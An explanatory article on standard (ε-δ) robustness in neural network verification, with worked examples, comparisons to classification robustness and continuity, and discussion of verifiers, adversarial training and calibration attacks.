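# Standard robustness of neural networks: a bound on how far the output may move when the input is perturbed

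## Background: networks as functions, perturbations and provable properties

A neural network has standard robustness around a chosen input if every input within a distance ε of it gives an output within a distance δ of the output at the chosen input. Researchers in neural network verification write programs called verifiers, which try to prove that such a property holds for every input in some region, or to find an input that violates it.

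Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls it unrealistic to prove that a network gives right answers, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, and people train networks precisely for tasks that are hard to define this way. Robustness is a weaker requirement that needs no such definition, because it only limits how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. According to Albarghouthi, researchers have studied it more than any other correctness property of networks.

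### Networks as functions

For a verifier, a neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, enters as 784 brightness values. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and one output. It computes 2x + 1 and then replaces the result by zero if it is negative:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The first step is a weighted sum, which multiplies the input by a weight (2) and adds a constant (1), called the bias. The second step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU puts a bend in the function. Without a bend of some kind, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

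Larger networks repeat the two steps in layers, each layer working on the numbers that the previous one produced. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs whose first layer forms x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂ and applies ReLU to each. Its second layer adds the first two results and subtracts the third:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The last two terms on the left always combine to x₂, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). Both outputs are close to the larger input, but nobody can tell at a glance from the weights whether this holds for every pair of inputs. Training produces a great many weights like these. *The 7th International Verification of Neural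 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists among its test cases an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

### Scores, probabilities, classes and quantities

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and it usually returns one number for each. These raw numbers are the scores, or logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into probabilities:

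probability of class i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the scores shift to 1.6 and 1.4, the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the first class wins in both cases even though the scores and probabilities have changed. Anyone bounding the change in a classifier's output therefore has to say whether they mean the scores, the probabilities or the predicted class.

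Regression networks raise no such question, because they return a quantity that someone wants to know. Bollig's examples include prices, weather forecasts and indicators of health. Collins Aerospace contributed three regression networks to the competition that Ladner and colleagues report. They take sensor readings from an aircraft component over several time steps and return its remaining useful life, which helps engineers schedule repairs. In the robustness tests for these networks, between 2 and 16 of the inputs may vary by 5% to 40%. Another regression network in the competition predicts how to run a power grid within its physical limits, and the property to prove is that its predictions never violate those limits by more than a set tolerance. None of these networks predicts a class, so one would have to divide the range of outputs into bands before asking whether a perturbation changes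 the decision.

### Distances and the ε-ball

The meaning of "within a distance ε" depends on how we measure the distance between two lists of numbers. Three measures are common, and all use the differences between corresponding entries. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The L2 or Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

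If the reference input x̂ is (0.50, 0.20) and the perturbed input is (0.53, 0.16), their entries differ by 0.03 and 0.04.

| Distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | larger of 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.04 |
| L1 | 0.03 + 0.04 | 0.07 |
| L2 | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) | 0.05 |

The ε-ball around x̂ is the set of all inputs whose distance from x̂ is at most ε. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) write it as {x : |x − x̂| ≤ ε} in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*. With ε = 0.05, the perturbed point above lies inside the L∞ ball, on the edge of the L2 ball (which is part of the ball) and outside the L1 ball. With two inputs, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball a disc and the L1 ball a diamond.

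A value of ε is close to useless unless the distance is stated with it, and the choice of distance matters more as inputs get longer. For example, an L∞ bound of 0.005 on a 784-pixel image lets every pixel change by up to 0.005 at once, so the perturbed image may be at an L1 distance of up to 3.92 and an L2 distance of up to 0.14 from the original.

Most verification work on images uses L∞, partly for convenience, since the L∞ ball is a box described completely by a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for Vehicle, a language for writing properties of networks, defines the ball this way. It also requires each perturbed pixel to stay between 0 and 1, because values outside that range are not valid in an image. The Euclidean ball involves squares, and the chapter warns that Marabou, a verifier that works with linear arithmetic, may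 be unable to handle distances other than L∞.

### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors drew attention to adversarial examples, a weakness that even very accurate networks share. An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it is very close to one the network handles well. In the Vehicle chapter's example, a network classifies a handwritten 0 correctly and with high confidence. After a slight perturbation, a person still sees a 0, but the network confidently classifies the image as a 5. High accuracy on a test set does not rule out this error, because the perturbed image is not in the test set.

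Testing more points does not help either. An ε-ball contains infinitely many inputs if pixels can take any real value. Even with 256 brightness levels, letting each of 784 pixels move by at most one level allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. Casadio and colleagues drew random points from ε-balls around images of clothing and traffic signs, and between 98% and 100% of the points met the robustness conditions they checked. But on networks with ordinary training, a verifier could prove robustness for at most 1.5% of the test images under any of their definitions. They conclude that random sampling makes a network look better than it is, because it misses the trickier adversarial examples.

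A directed search does better than random sampling, but it can still miss errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers everywhere nearby. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that increases the error while keeping it inside the ball. They ran it from 1,000 starting points for 5,000 steps each, and added a second suite of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the planted points, although no network had more than 75 inputs. In the two networks examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that get the right answer, so the regions of error were very thin. These networks are artificial, so they can't be used to estimate how often real networks have such regions, but the result proves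 that errors can exist even when a strong attack finds none.

### Formulas, queries and answers

To rule out every adversarial example in a ball, one needs a statement about all the inputs in it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form that most verifiers work with:

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The sign ∀ stands for "for all", and the arrow for "if … then". P is a condition on the input, f is the network, and Q is a condition on the output. An "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second false, so the formula does not constrain the network on inputs that do not meet P. When P is "x lies in the ε-ball around x̂", the formula constrains the network only inside the ball. There, "for all" includes inputs that occur in no data set, which is why Cordeiro and colleagues count robustness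 among the properties that a network cannot learn from data alone. A counterexample is an input that meets P but whose output violates Q, and a single one makes the whole formula false. An adversarial example is a counterexample to a robustness property, found in the ball around an input that the network gets right.

The conditions need not involve a ball. The oldest set of test problems in the field concerns ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property in the set requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. P consists of ranges for five measurements, such as distance and speed, and Q restricts which advice the network may give.

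A verification query gives a verifier a condition on inputs, a network, and a condition on outputs. The standard language for writing queries is VNN-LIB, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. A VNN-LIB query lists inequalities on input and output variables, and the network is kept in a separate file. The older version had no shorthand for long lists of numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues report a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

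The output condition in a verification query typically describes the behaviour that the user does *not* want, and the verifier looks for an input that produces it (*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, 2022). Suppose that the function max(0, 2x + 1) should stay at or below 3.25 whenever x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The verifier then searches for an x in that interval with an output above 3.25. The output is at most 3.2, so the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property is proved. If the limit were 3.15, the query would be satisfiable ("sat"), with x = 1.1 as a counterexample.

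The third possible answer is "unknown", and Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers shows how it can arise even when the property is true. If both inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1, the output never exceeds 1.2, because the larger input is at most 1.1. A simple verifier, however, may track only a lower and an upper limit for each intermediate number. It finds that max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at most 0.2 and x₂ is at most 1.1, and adds these to get 1.3. The two terms can never reach their maxima together, but the verifier cannot tell this from their separate limits. Its bound of 1.3 is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays within 1.2, so it answers "unknown". A more thorough verifier can split the problem into the case where x₁ is larger and the case where x₂ is, and get a bound of 1.1 in each.

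Both verifiers in this example are sound, which *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining what networks do, defines as certifying only what is true. They differ in completeness. Given enough time, a complete verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample for every query, whereas an incomplete one, as *E-Globe* (2026) describes it, leaves some queries undecided. Time is often short in practice, so a complete verifier may also return "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the property.

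The scoring in the annual competition reflects these differences. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, which discourages guessing. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple is a deliberately simple incomplete verifier that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's total, but only 544 proofs.

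## The definition, part by part

Standard robustness around a reference input x̂, written SR(ε, δ, x̂), is the statement

for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The single bars stand for the input distance and the double bars for the output distance. These can be different measures, since a network may take in pixels and return prices. In the general form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) from the previous section, P is "x lies in the ε-ball around x̂" and Q is "the output lies within δ of f(x̂)". Geometrically, the network must send every point in the ε-ball around x̂ into the δ-ball around f(x̂).

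The property has six fixed parts: the network f, the reference input x̂, the numbers ε and δ, and the two distances. Only x varies. Changing any of the six produces a different property, so a proof for one photograph does not apply to another, or to the same photograph after the network is retrained.

A counterexample is an input x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε and ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ > δ. It may be hard to find, but it is easy to check by running the network on x and x̂ and measuring the two distances. The reference input x̂ is never a counterexample, since its output differs from f(x̂) by zero. The definition uses ≤ for both bounds, so an input at a distance of exactly ε is inside the ball, and an output change of exactly δ is acceptable. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) prints the definition with < in both places, but one of its proofs sets δ = 0. No distance is smaller than zero,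 so that proof only works with ≤.

Once x̂ is fixed, f(x̂) is a constant that a single run of the network gives, so Q is a condition on f(x) alone. For example, if f(x̂) = (1, 2), δ = 0.3 and the output distance is L∞, then Q requires the first output to lie between 0.7 and 1.3 and the second between 1.7 and 2.3. Under this distance, a network with m outputs needs 2m such inequalities, all linear.

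The constant f(x̂) can also be part of the network. Wurm builds a larger network from two copies of f. One copy has no connection to the input, and its first biases are the entries of x̂, so it computes f(x̂) for every input. The other copy computes f(x), and a final layer subtracts one result from the other. Wurm needs this construction to compare the difficulty of different verification problems.

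All this assumes a fixed reference input x̂. Global standard robustness requires the same bound for every pair of inputs within ε of each other. Because x̂ then varies too, f(x̂) is no longer a constant, and a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together, one for each input.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

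h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f(x) = (2h₁ − h₂, h₁ + h₂)

Let x̂ = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, with L∞ for both distances. At x̂ both ReLUs return 1, so f(x̂) = (1, 2).

In the ball, x₁ runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the network reduces to

first output = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂

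second output = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

Subtracting f(x̂) = (1, 2) from f(x) leaves deviations of (x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ and 2(x₁ − 1). For every input in the ball, x₁ − 1 and x₂ are each at most 0.1 in size, so the first deviation is at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 in size and the second at most 0.2. The L∞ distance is the larger of the two sizes, so it never exceeds 0.4, which proves the property with δ = 0.4.

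With δ = 0.3 the property fails, and the input (1.1, 0.1) is a counterexample.

| Input | Output | Input distance from x̂ | Output distance from f(x̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0) | (1.1, 2.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.1) | (1.3, 2) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (1.1, −0.1) | (0.8, 2.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | (1.4, 2.2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A tester who moved one input at a time would never see a deviation above 0.3, and might conclude that δ = 0.3 holds. To exceed the bound, both inputs must move in the same direction. The counterexamples fill two triangles at opposite corners of the ball, which together cover one twelfth of its area, so random sampling would soon find one. With δ = 0.39, the triangles shrink to 1/1,200 of the area, but the property is still false.

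If this network were a classifier, its decision would stay the same throughout the ball, because the second output always exceeds the first by at least 0.6. It would still fail standard robustness with δ = 0.3.

### What happens when ε or δ changes

The property gets weaker as ε shrinks, because fewer inputs have to meet the condition, and as δ grows, because the condition is easier to meet. A proof of SR(0.1, 0.4, x̂) for the network above therefore also proves SR(0.05, 0.4, x̂) and SR(0.1, 0.5, x̂). A counterexample remains valid when ε grows or δ shrinks. The input (1.1, 0.1) refutes δ = 0.3 for every ball that contains it, and also refutes every smaller δ.

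When ε and δ both grow, neither property implies the other. SR(0.1, 0.4, x̂) does not restrict the outputs for inputs more than 0.1 from x̂, while SR(0.2, 0.8, x̂) allows the output to change by up to 0.8 even for inputs close to x̂. So it makes little sense to rank networks by ε alone, and comparing values of δ requires knowing the scale of the outputs. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) train a network on images of handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Casadio and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and δ = 10 for images of clothing and traffic signs. Their networks cut off every score at −100 and 100, so two outputs can differ by as much as 200, and δ = 10 is a twentieth of that.

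Removing inputs from the ball, like shrinking it, makes the property easier to satisfy. Like the Vehicle tutorial, Flinkow and colleagues leave out images with invalid pixel values. This can make a false property true if the only counterexamples were invalid images.

Defining δ in terms of ε can cause problems. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks standard robustness for a small network that steers a drone, with δ = L\*/ε, where L\* is a fixed number. The paper started from a limit on the rate of change, but the verifier, Marabou, could not include the input distance in the formula. With δ = L\*/ε, halving ε shrinks the ball and doubles the tolerance, and both changes weaken the property. A limit of L\* on the rate of change would instead imply δ = L\*ε. At ε = 0.1, L\*/ε is a hundred times as large as L\*ε.

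Extreme values of ε and δ make the property either trivial or very strict:

- With ε = 0, the ball contains only x̂, and every network passes.
- With δ = 0, the output has to be constant on the whole ball. The network worked out above fails this for every ε above zero, since its second output changes whenever x₁ does.
- With δ as large as the widest possible difference between two outputs, every network passes. For probabilities measured in L∞ this happens at δ = 1, and for the clamped scores above at δ = 200.

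A tolerance of zero is far too strict for most networks, but Wurm uses it to express the requirement that a classifier's decision stay the same across the ball. Wurm adds layers to the classifier so that the new network returns zero wherever a chosen class has the highest score and a positive number everywhere else. If the new network returns zero at x̂ and satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0, then it returns zero on the whole ball, so the chosen class has the highest score throughout.

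Between the extremes there is a smallest tolerance for which the property holds:

δ\*(ε) = the maximum of ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ over all x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε

SR(ε, δ, x̂) is true exactly when δ is at least δ\*(ε). The maximum exists for every ReLU network because the network is continuous and the ball is closed and bounded. In the worked example, δ\*(0.1) = 0.4. The same algebra gives δ\*(ε) = 4ε for every ε up to 0.5, because neither ReLU crosses its bend within that range.

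For a large network, nobody can read δ\* directly from the weights, but it can be bounded from both sides. The deviation at any input tried is a lower bound, and any sound proof gives an upper bound. In the example, moving one input at a time shows that δ\* is at least 0.3. The simple verifier from the previous section tracks separate limits for h₁ and h₂ and finds only that each lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This puts the first output between 0.4 and 1.6, which proves δ = 0.6. For a tolerance of 0.5, the verifier returns "unknown", although the property is true.

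### How the property differs from continuity

The formula resembles the definition of a continuous function. A function f is continuous at x̂ if for every δ > 0 there is some ε > 0 such that all inputs within ε of x̂ give outputs within δ of f(x̂). (Most textbooks swap the two letters, using ε for the output and δ for the input.) Continuity is thus a condition on infinitely many pairs of numbers, and ε may be arbitrarily small, whereas standard robustness fixes both numbers beforehand. Wurm describes the property as being "ε-δ-continuous" at a point, which is a reasonable name if it isn't shortened to "continuous", since that is a different property.

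A continuous function can fail to meet the standard robustness bound. The function 100x is continuous everywhere, but with x̂ = 0, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 it breaks the bound, because it reaches 10 at the edge of the ball. It meets δ = 1 with ε = 0.01, which is enough for continuity, since continuity at x̂ only requires that some positive ε work for each δ > 0. But a guarantee that stops at 0.01 doesn't help someone who needs protection against perturbations of 0.1. Similarly, the worked network meets a tolerance of 0.3 for ε = 0.075 but not for ε = 0.1.

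A discontinuous function can also satisfy standard robustness. For example, a function that is 0 for negative inputs and 0.3 for all others jumps at x̂ = 0, but with δ = 0.4 it is robust there for every ε, because the jump is smaller than δ. Wurm gives a more extreme example, a function that returns x when x is rational and 0 when it is not. It is discontinuous at every point except 0, but its output is never larger in magnitude than its input, so it satisfies the definition at x̂ = 0 whenever δ is at least ε. Wurm uses it to show that limiting how far the output moves from its value at a single reference point does not make a function continuous around that point.

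No ReLU network behaves like either of these functions, because weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous and so is anything built from them. Since all ReLU networks are continuous, continuity can't distinguish a robust one from a fragile one with many adversarial examples. Continuity at x̂ means that the smallest valid tolerance, δ\*(ε), approaches zero as ε does, whereas standard robustness limits δ\* at one chosen value of ε.

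### Where the formula came from

Casadio and colleagues arrived at the definition while comparing ways of training robust networks. They identified the logical property that each method implicitly optimizes for, which for adversarial training was standard robustness.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss L(x̂, y), which measures how badly the network's output for the training input x̂ fits the true label y. Adversarial training replaces this with the worst loss anywhere in the ball:

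the maximum of L(x, y) over all x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for an input with a high loss. The earliest search method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It moves every entry of x̂ by ε in the direction that increases the loss, according to the slope at the starting point. The perturbed input is then at a corner of the L∞ ball, as are the worst inputs in the worked example. Projected gradient descent, described in the previous section, takes many such steps. After either search, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the input it found.

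To express this procedure in logic, Casadio and colleagues assumed that there is a largest acceptable output change δ, and wrote down the formula. This assumption is significant because the training objective contains no δ. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss without setting a threshold at which the loss is low enough.

The objective also differs from the formula in that its loss compares f(x) with the label y, whereas standard robustness compares f(x) with f(x̂). For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which with a single true class is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives that class. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.55 at x̂ and 0.95 at some perturbed input. The loss falls from 0.60 to 0.05, so adversarial training does not penalize the change. Yet the probability has moved by 0.4, which violates standard robustness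 for any δ below 0.4. Now suppose that another network's output probabilities are constant throughout the ball, with a probability of 0.1 for the true class. This network satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0, but its loss is 2.30 everywhere, so adversarial training would keep adjusting it.

The reading is partly right, because a low enough adversarial loss implies standard robustness of the probabilities. If adversarial training brings the loss to at most c on the whole ball, then the true class has a probability of at least e^(−c) everywhere in the ball, and every other class has at most 1 − e^(−c), so no probability can move by more than 1 − e^(−c). A worst loss of 0.05, for instance, guarantees standard robustness of the probabilities with δ = 0.049 in L∞. The guarantee does not extend to the scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The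 converse is false, as the steadily wrong network shows. Standard robustness is therefore best seen as a new property that shares the worst case over a ball with adversarial training, rather than as a translation of the training objective.

Later work has tended to blur the difference between keeping the output within the bound and classifying the input correctly. In their introduction, Flinkow and colleagues describe adversarial training as finding a perturbation that breaks the bound δ, then training the network to classify that input correctly. The training objective they give a few pages later includes the label but not δ. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, write out the property in the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also explain training for it as finding the worst violation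 and then teaching the network to classify it correctly. But an input can violate the bound and still be classified correctly, which leaves no classification to correct.

A loss that does match the formula is easy to write, and Flinkow and colleagues use one in their experiments:

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)

The training loss is zero when the output change is within the tolerance δ, and otherwise equals the excess. At the input (1.1, 0.1) of the worked example, the loss is 0.1 for δ = 0.3 and zero for δ = 0.4. It does not depend on a label. Cordeiro and colleagues regard mismatches between what people train for and what they verify as a general problem of the field, even for simple robustness properties. They would like software to generate both the training loss and the verification query from a single written specification.

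### Why the formula uses f(x̂) and not the label

Some researchers do put the label into the constraint, and require |f(x) − y| ≤ δ for every x in the ball. Casadio and colleagues argue against this. They have in mind a training method that adds two losses:

α × (loss for wrong predictions) + β × (loss for breaking the constraint)

The weights α and β let an engineer decide how much accuracy matters relative to robustness. Standard robustness compares the output on a perturbed input with the network's current output at x̂, so β weights only robustness. If the constraint used the label instead, β would also penalize a network whose output is wrong at x̂ but doesn't change around it, and accuracy would count under both weights.

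The argument is about training, but it also applies to verification. Suppose a network estimates that an aircraft component will last another 95 flights, the true figure is 120, and δ = 5. The version with the label fails at x̂ itself, before any perturbation, and this failure doesn't show how the network responds to sensor noise. Standard robustness requires only that the estimates stay between 90 and 100 when the input is perturbed. It can also be checked for inputs without labels, which include nearly all the inputs a network receives in use.

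The definition loses little by leaving out the label, because standard robustness and the error at x̂ together bound the error everywhere in the ball. If the output at x̂ is within γ of the label and standard robustness holds with tolerance δ, then by the triangle inequality every output in the ball is within γ + δ of the label. Conversely, if every output in the ball is within δ of the label, then standard robustness holds with tolerance 2δ.

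The drawback is that a useless network can satisfy standard robustness. A network that returns the same output for every input satisfies it around every x̂, with δ = 0 and any ε. During training, f(x̂) also changes each time the weights are updated. The training program can therefore reduce the constraint loss by moving f(x) towards f(x̂), by moving f(x̂) towards f(x), or by making the output the same for all inputs. The loss for wrong predictions has to prevent this last outcome, so its weight α cannot be zero.

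### The same name for different properties

The word "standard" can mislead readers of other papers in this literature. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) uses "standard local robustness" for the requirement that the predicted class stay the same throughout the ball. That is classification robustness, and the name is understandable because most verification work on classifiers deals with this property. The paper's closest equivalent to the formula in this section is called "smoothness". It requires the network's confidence in the class it predicts at x̂, in per cent, to change by less than a threshold τ. If we treat this confidence as the network's whole output, smoothness is standard robustness with τ in place of δ and < in place of ≤.

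| Work | Name | Condition on every x in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Casadio and colleagues | standard robustness | output within δ of f(x̂) |
| Flinkow and colleagues | local robustness, standard robustness | output within δ of f(x̂) |
| Wurm | ε-δ-standard robustness | output within δ of f(x̂) |
| Affeldt and colleagues | ε-δ-robustness | output within δ of f(x̂), in L∞ |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | robustness | output within δ of f(x̂) |
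| Afzal and colleagues | standard local robustness | same predicted class as x̂ |
| Afzal and colleagues | smoothness | confidence in the class predicted at x̂ changes by less than τ |

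## The case for bounding the change in the output

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding classification robustness where possible. They argue that requiring the class to stay the same is a poor test of networks around inputs where the right answer is uncertain, and that bounding the change in the output works better there.

### Four perturbations of a 7

The argument uses two hypothetical images that a network classifies as a 7. The network gives the first image an 85% chance of being a 7. One small perturbation lowers this to 83%, and the classification stays 7. Another lowers it from 85% to 45%, and the classification changes to 9. The second image is ambiguous, and the network gives it only a 51% chance of being a 7. One perturbation lowers this to 49%, which changes the classification to 9. Another raises it from 51% to 91%, and the classification stays 7.

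To compare the two properties exactly, suppose the network assigns all the probability to 7 and 9, the output distance is L∞, and δ = 0.1.

| Probability of a 7 | Output distance | Within δ = 0.1? | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 85% → 45% | 0.40 | no | no |
| 51% → 49% | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 51% → 91% | 0.40 | no | yes |

The properties agree about the first image and disagree about the second, and any δ from 0.02 to just under 0.40 gives the same pattern. Casadio and colleagues blame classification robustness for both disagreements. The drop from 51% to 49% is a false alarm, because the network's confidence was rightly low before the perturbation and is still low after it. The rise from 51% to 91% is a missed fault, because a little noise has made the network's confidence in an ambiguous image far too high. Classification robustness still holds there because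 the class is still 7.

Their conclusion that the two properties agree where confidence is high is only half true. If the leading class has a probability above 0.5 + δ at x̂, standard robustness keeps it above 0.5 throughout the ball, so the class can't change. False alarms are therefore limited to less confident predictions, but missed faults can also occur in confident ones, which makes their case stronger than their examples suggest. For instance, a drop from 85% to 60% breaks the bound of 0.1 but leaves the class at 7.

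### When the confidence matters

Many people and systems use the probability, so a missed fault can do harm. Defenders of classification robustness reply that the rise to 91% changes nothing if a system acts on the class alone, and in that case they are right. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites studies in which people rely more on an AI system when it reports high confidence, and in which a few confidently wrong answers damage their trust.

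The same paper shows that an attacker can produce such faults deliberately, by searching for a perturbation that distorts the network's confidence without changing the predicted class. One attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, as in the rise from 51% to 91%. Another narrows the gap between that probability and the probability of the second most likely class. A third combines the two, maximising confidence on inputs the network misclassifies and minimising it on inputs the network classifies correctly.

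Obadinma and colleagues also calculate the worst case for the third attack. They measure the damage by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. For a classifier with K classes and accuracy q, the attack can raise this error to at most 1 − q/K, which is 0.91 for ten classes and 90% accuracy. Classification robustness cannot rule this out, because the attack doesn't change the predicted classes. Standard robustness of the probabilities limits the damage, since under L∞ the highest probability cannot move by more than δ.

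Training a network to stay accurate under attack doesn't reliably protect its confidence either. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports perturbations that make confidence scores much less reliable but leave accuracy unchanged, even for classifiers trained this way. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, raise the problem for medical images, where later decisions often depend on the confidence, and note that existing guarantees deal almost exclusively with the predicted class. Their method estimates how far the confidence can move by multiplying the size of the perturbation by the slope of the confidence at the original image. This estimate is weaker than a proof of standard robustness, because the slope may be steeper elsewhere in the ball.

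### Inputs near a class boundary

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, had already made the argument from uncertain inputs. They compare requiring an unchanged label with bounding the change in each label's confidence, which is standard robustness with an L∞ output distance and < in place of ≤. (They swap the symbols, using δ for the input bound and ε for the output tolerance.) An input deep inside the region of 7s should keep its label over a large ball, but one near the boundary with the 9s may change label within a tiny ball. Requiring an unchanged label therefore means choosing ε separately for different inputs. A bound on the change in confidence makes sense for both inputs, possibly with the same ε and δ, so Katz and colleagues consider it superior.

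Casadio and colleagues extend the point from single inputs to all realistic ones. They call standard robustness "globally desirable", meaning that one can reasonably want it everywhere, but say that classification robustness is not. A series of images can gradually turn a clear 7 into a clear 9, with each image within ε of the one before. If the class had to stay the same within ε of every image, the whole series would share one class, and the network would have to call the clear 9 a 7. An accurate classifier must therefore violate classification robustness somewhere along the series. Standard robustness only limits how much the output can change at each step, so with δ = 0.1, the probability of a 7 can fall from 95% to 5% in nine or more steps.

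The same conflict can arise within a training set. Suppose one image is labelled 7, another is labelled 9, and their balls overlap. Classification robustness then requires the network to classify every image in the overlap as both a 7 and a 9, which is impossible. Standard robustness never leads to this contradiction, because a network with constant output satisfies it around every input. It may still conflict with accuracy if the two images need very different outputs.

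Casadio and colleagues concede that training points usually lie away from class boundaries, reasoning that most data sets give each input a single label. This is weak evidence, since the person labelling an ambiguous image may simply have had to pick one. They also warn that training for an unchanged class could greatly reduce accuracy on data with many uncertain images, but their own experiments do not show such a loss. A network trained with randomly perturbed copies of the clothing images reached 88.6% accuracy, against 88.2% with ordinary training. They thus explain where classification robustness goes wrong, but not how often this happens in practice.

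*RoMA* (2021) also reduces false alarms, but without bounding the output change. It counts a change of class only if the network gives the new class a confidence above some threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the drop from 51% to 49% no longer counts, because the 9 has only 51%. But the drop from 85% to 45% doesn't count either, because the 9 has only 55%. The rise to 91% doesn't count because the class stays the same.

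### Outputs that are not classes

Standard robustness also applies to regression networks, which have no classes to keep unchanged. One example is the small network that steers the gliding drone mentioned earlier. It takes in six numbers describing the drone's motion and position and returns one number, which sets how far to shift the drone's centre of mass. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* treats this as regression because the drone's motion is continuous. The task also has no fixed regions of safe or unsafe positions that could serve as classes, since being safe means staying close to a planned path.

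Splitting the commands into two classes at 0.187, the value that separates pitching up from pitching down, would repeat both errors from the digit example. A change from 0.186 to 0.188 would count as a new decision, although the paper treats both as intermediate commands, while a change from 0.188 to a much larger value would not count as one.

Control also gives a positive reason to want the bound. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, to argue that a network's commands should not differ drastically in similar surroundings. They state this requirement for every pair of similar inputs, which is global standard robustness, but the reason applies equally around a single reference input. The argument assumes that the right command varies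 gradually. A network that decides whether to make an emergency stop has to switch at some point, and a tight bound would be wrong there.

A bound on the output can also be part of a safety argument for the whole vehicle. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) combines guarantees about a network's predicted classes or quantities with control methods designed for a known range of uncertainty. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), Wang, Huang and Zhu simulate a car that uses a network to estimate the distance to the car in front from a camera image. By analysing the controller, they show that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The network's largest error on their data is 0.0730, and they prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range moves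 the estimate by at most 0.0568. The total error is therefore at most 0.1298, which is within the safe limit.

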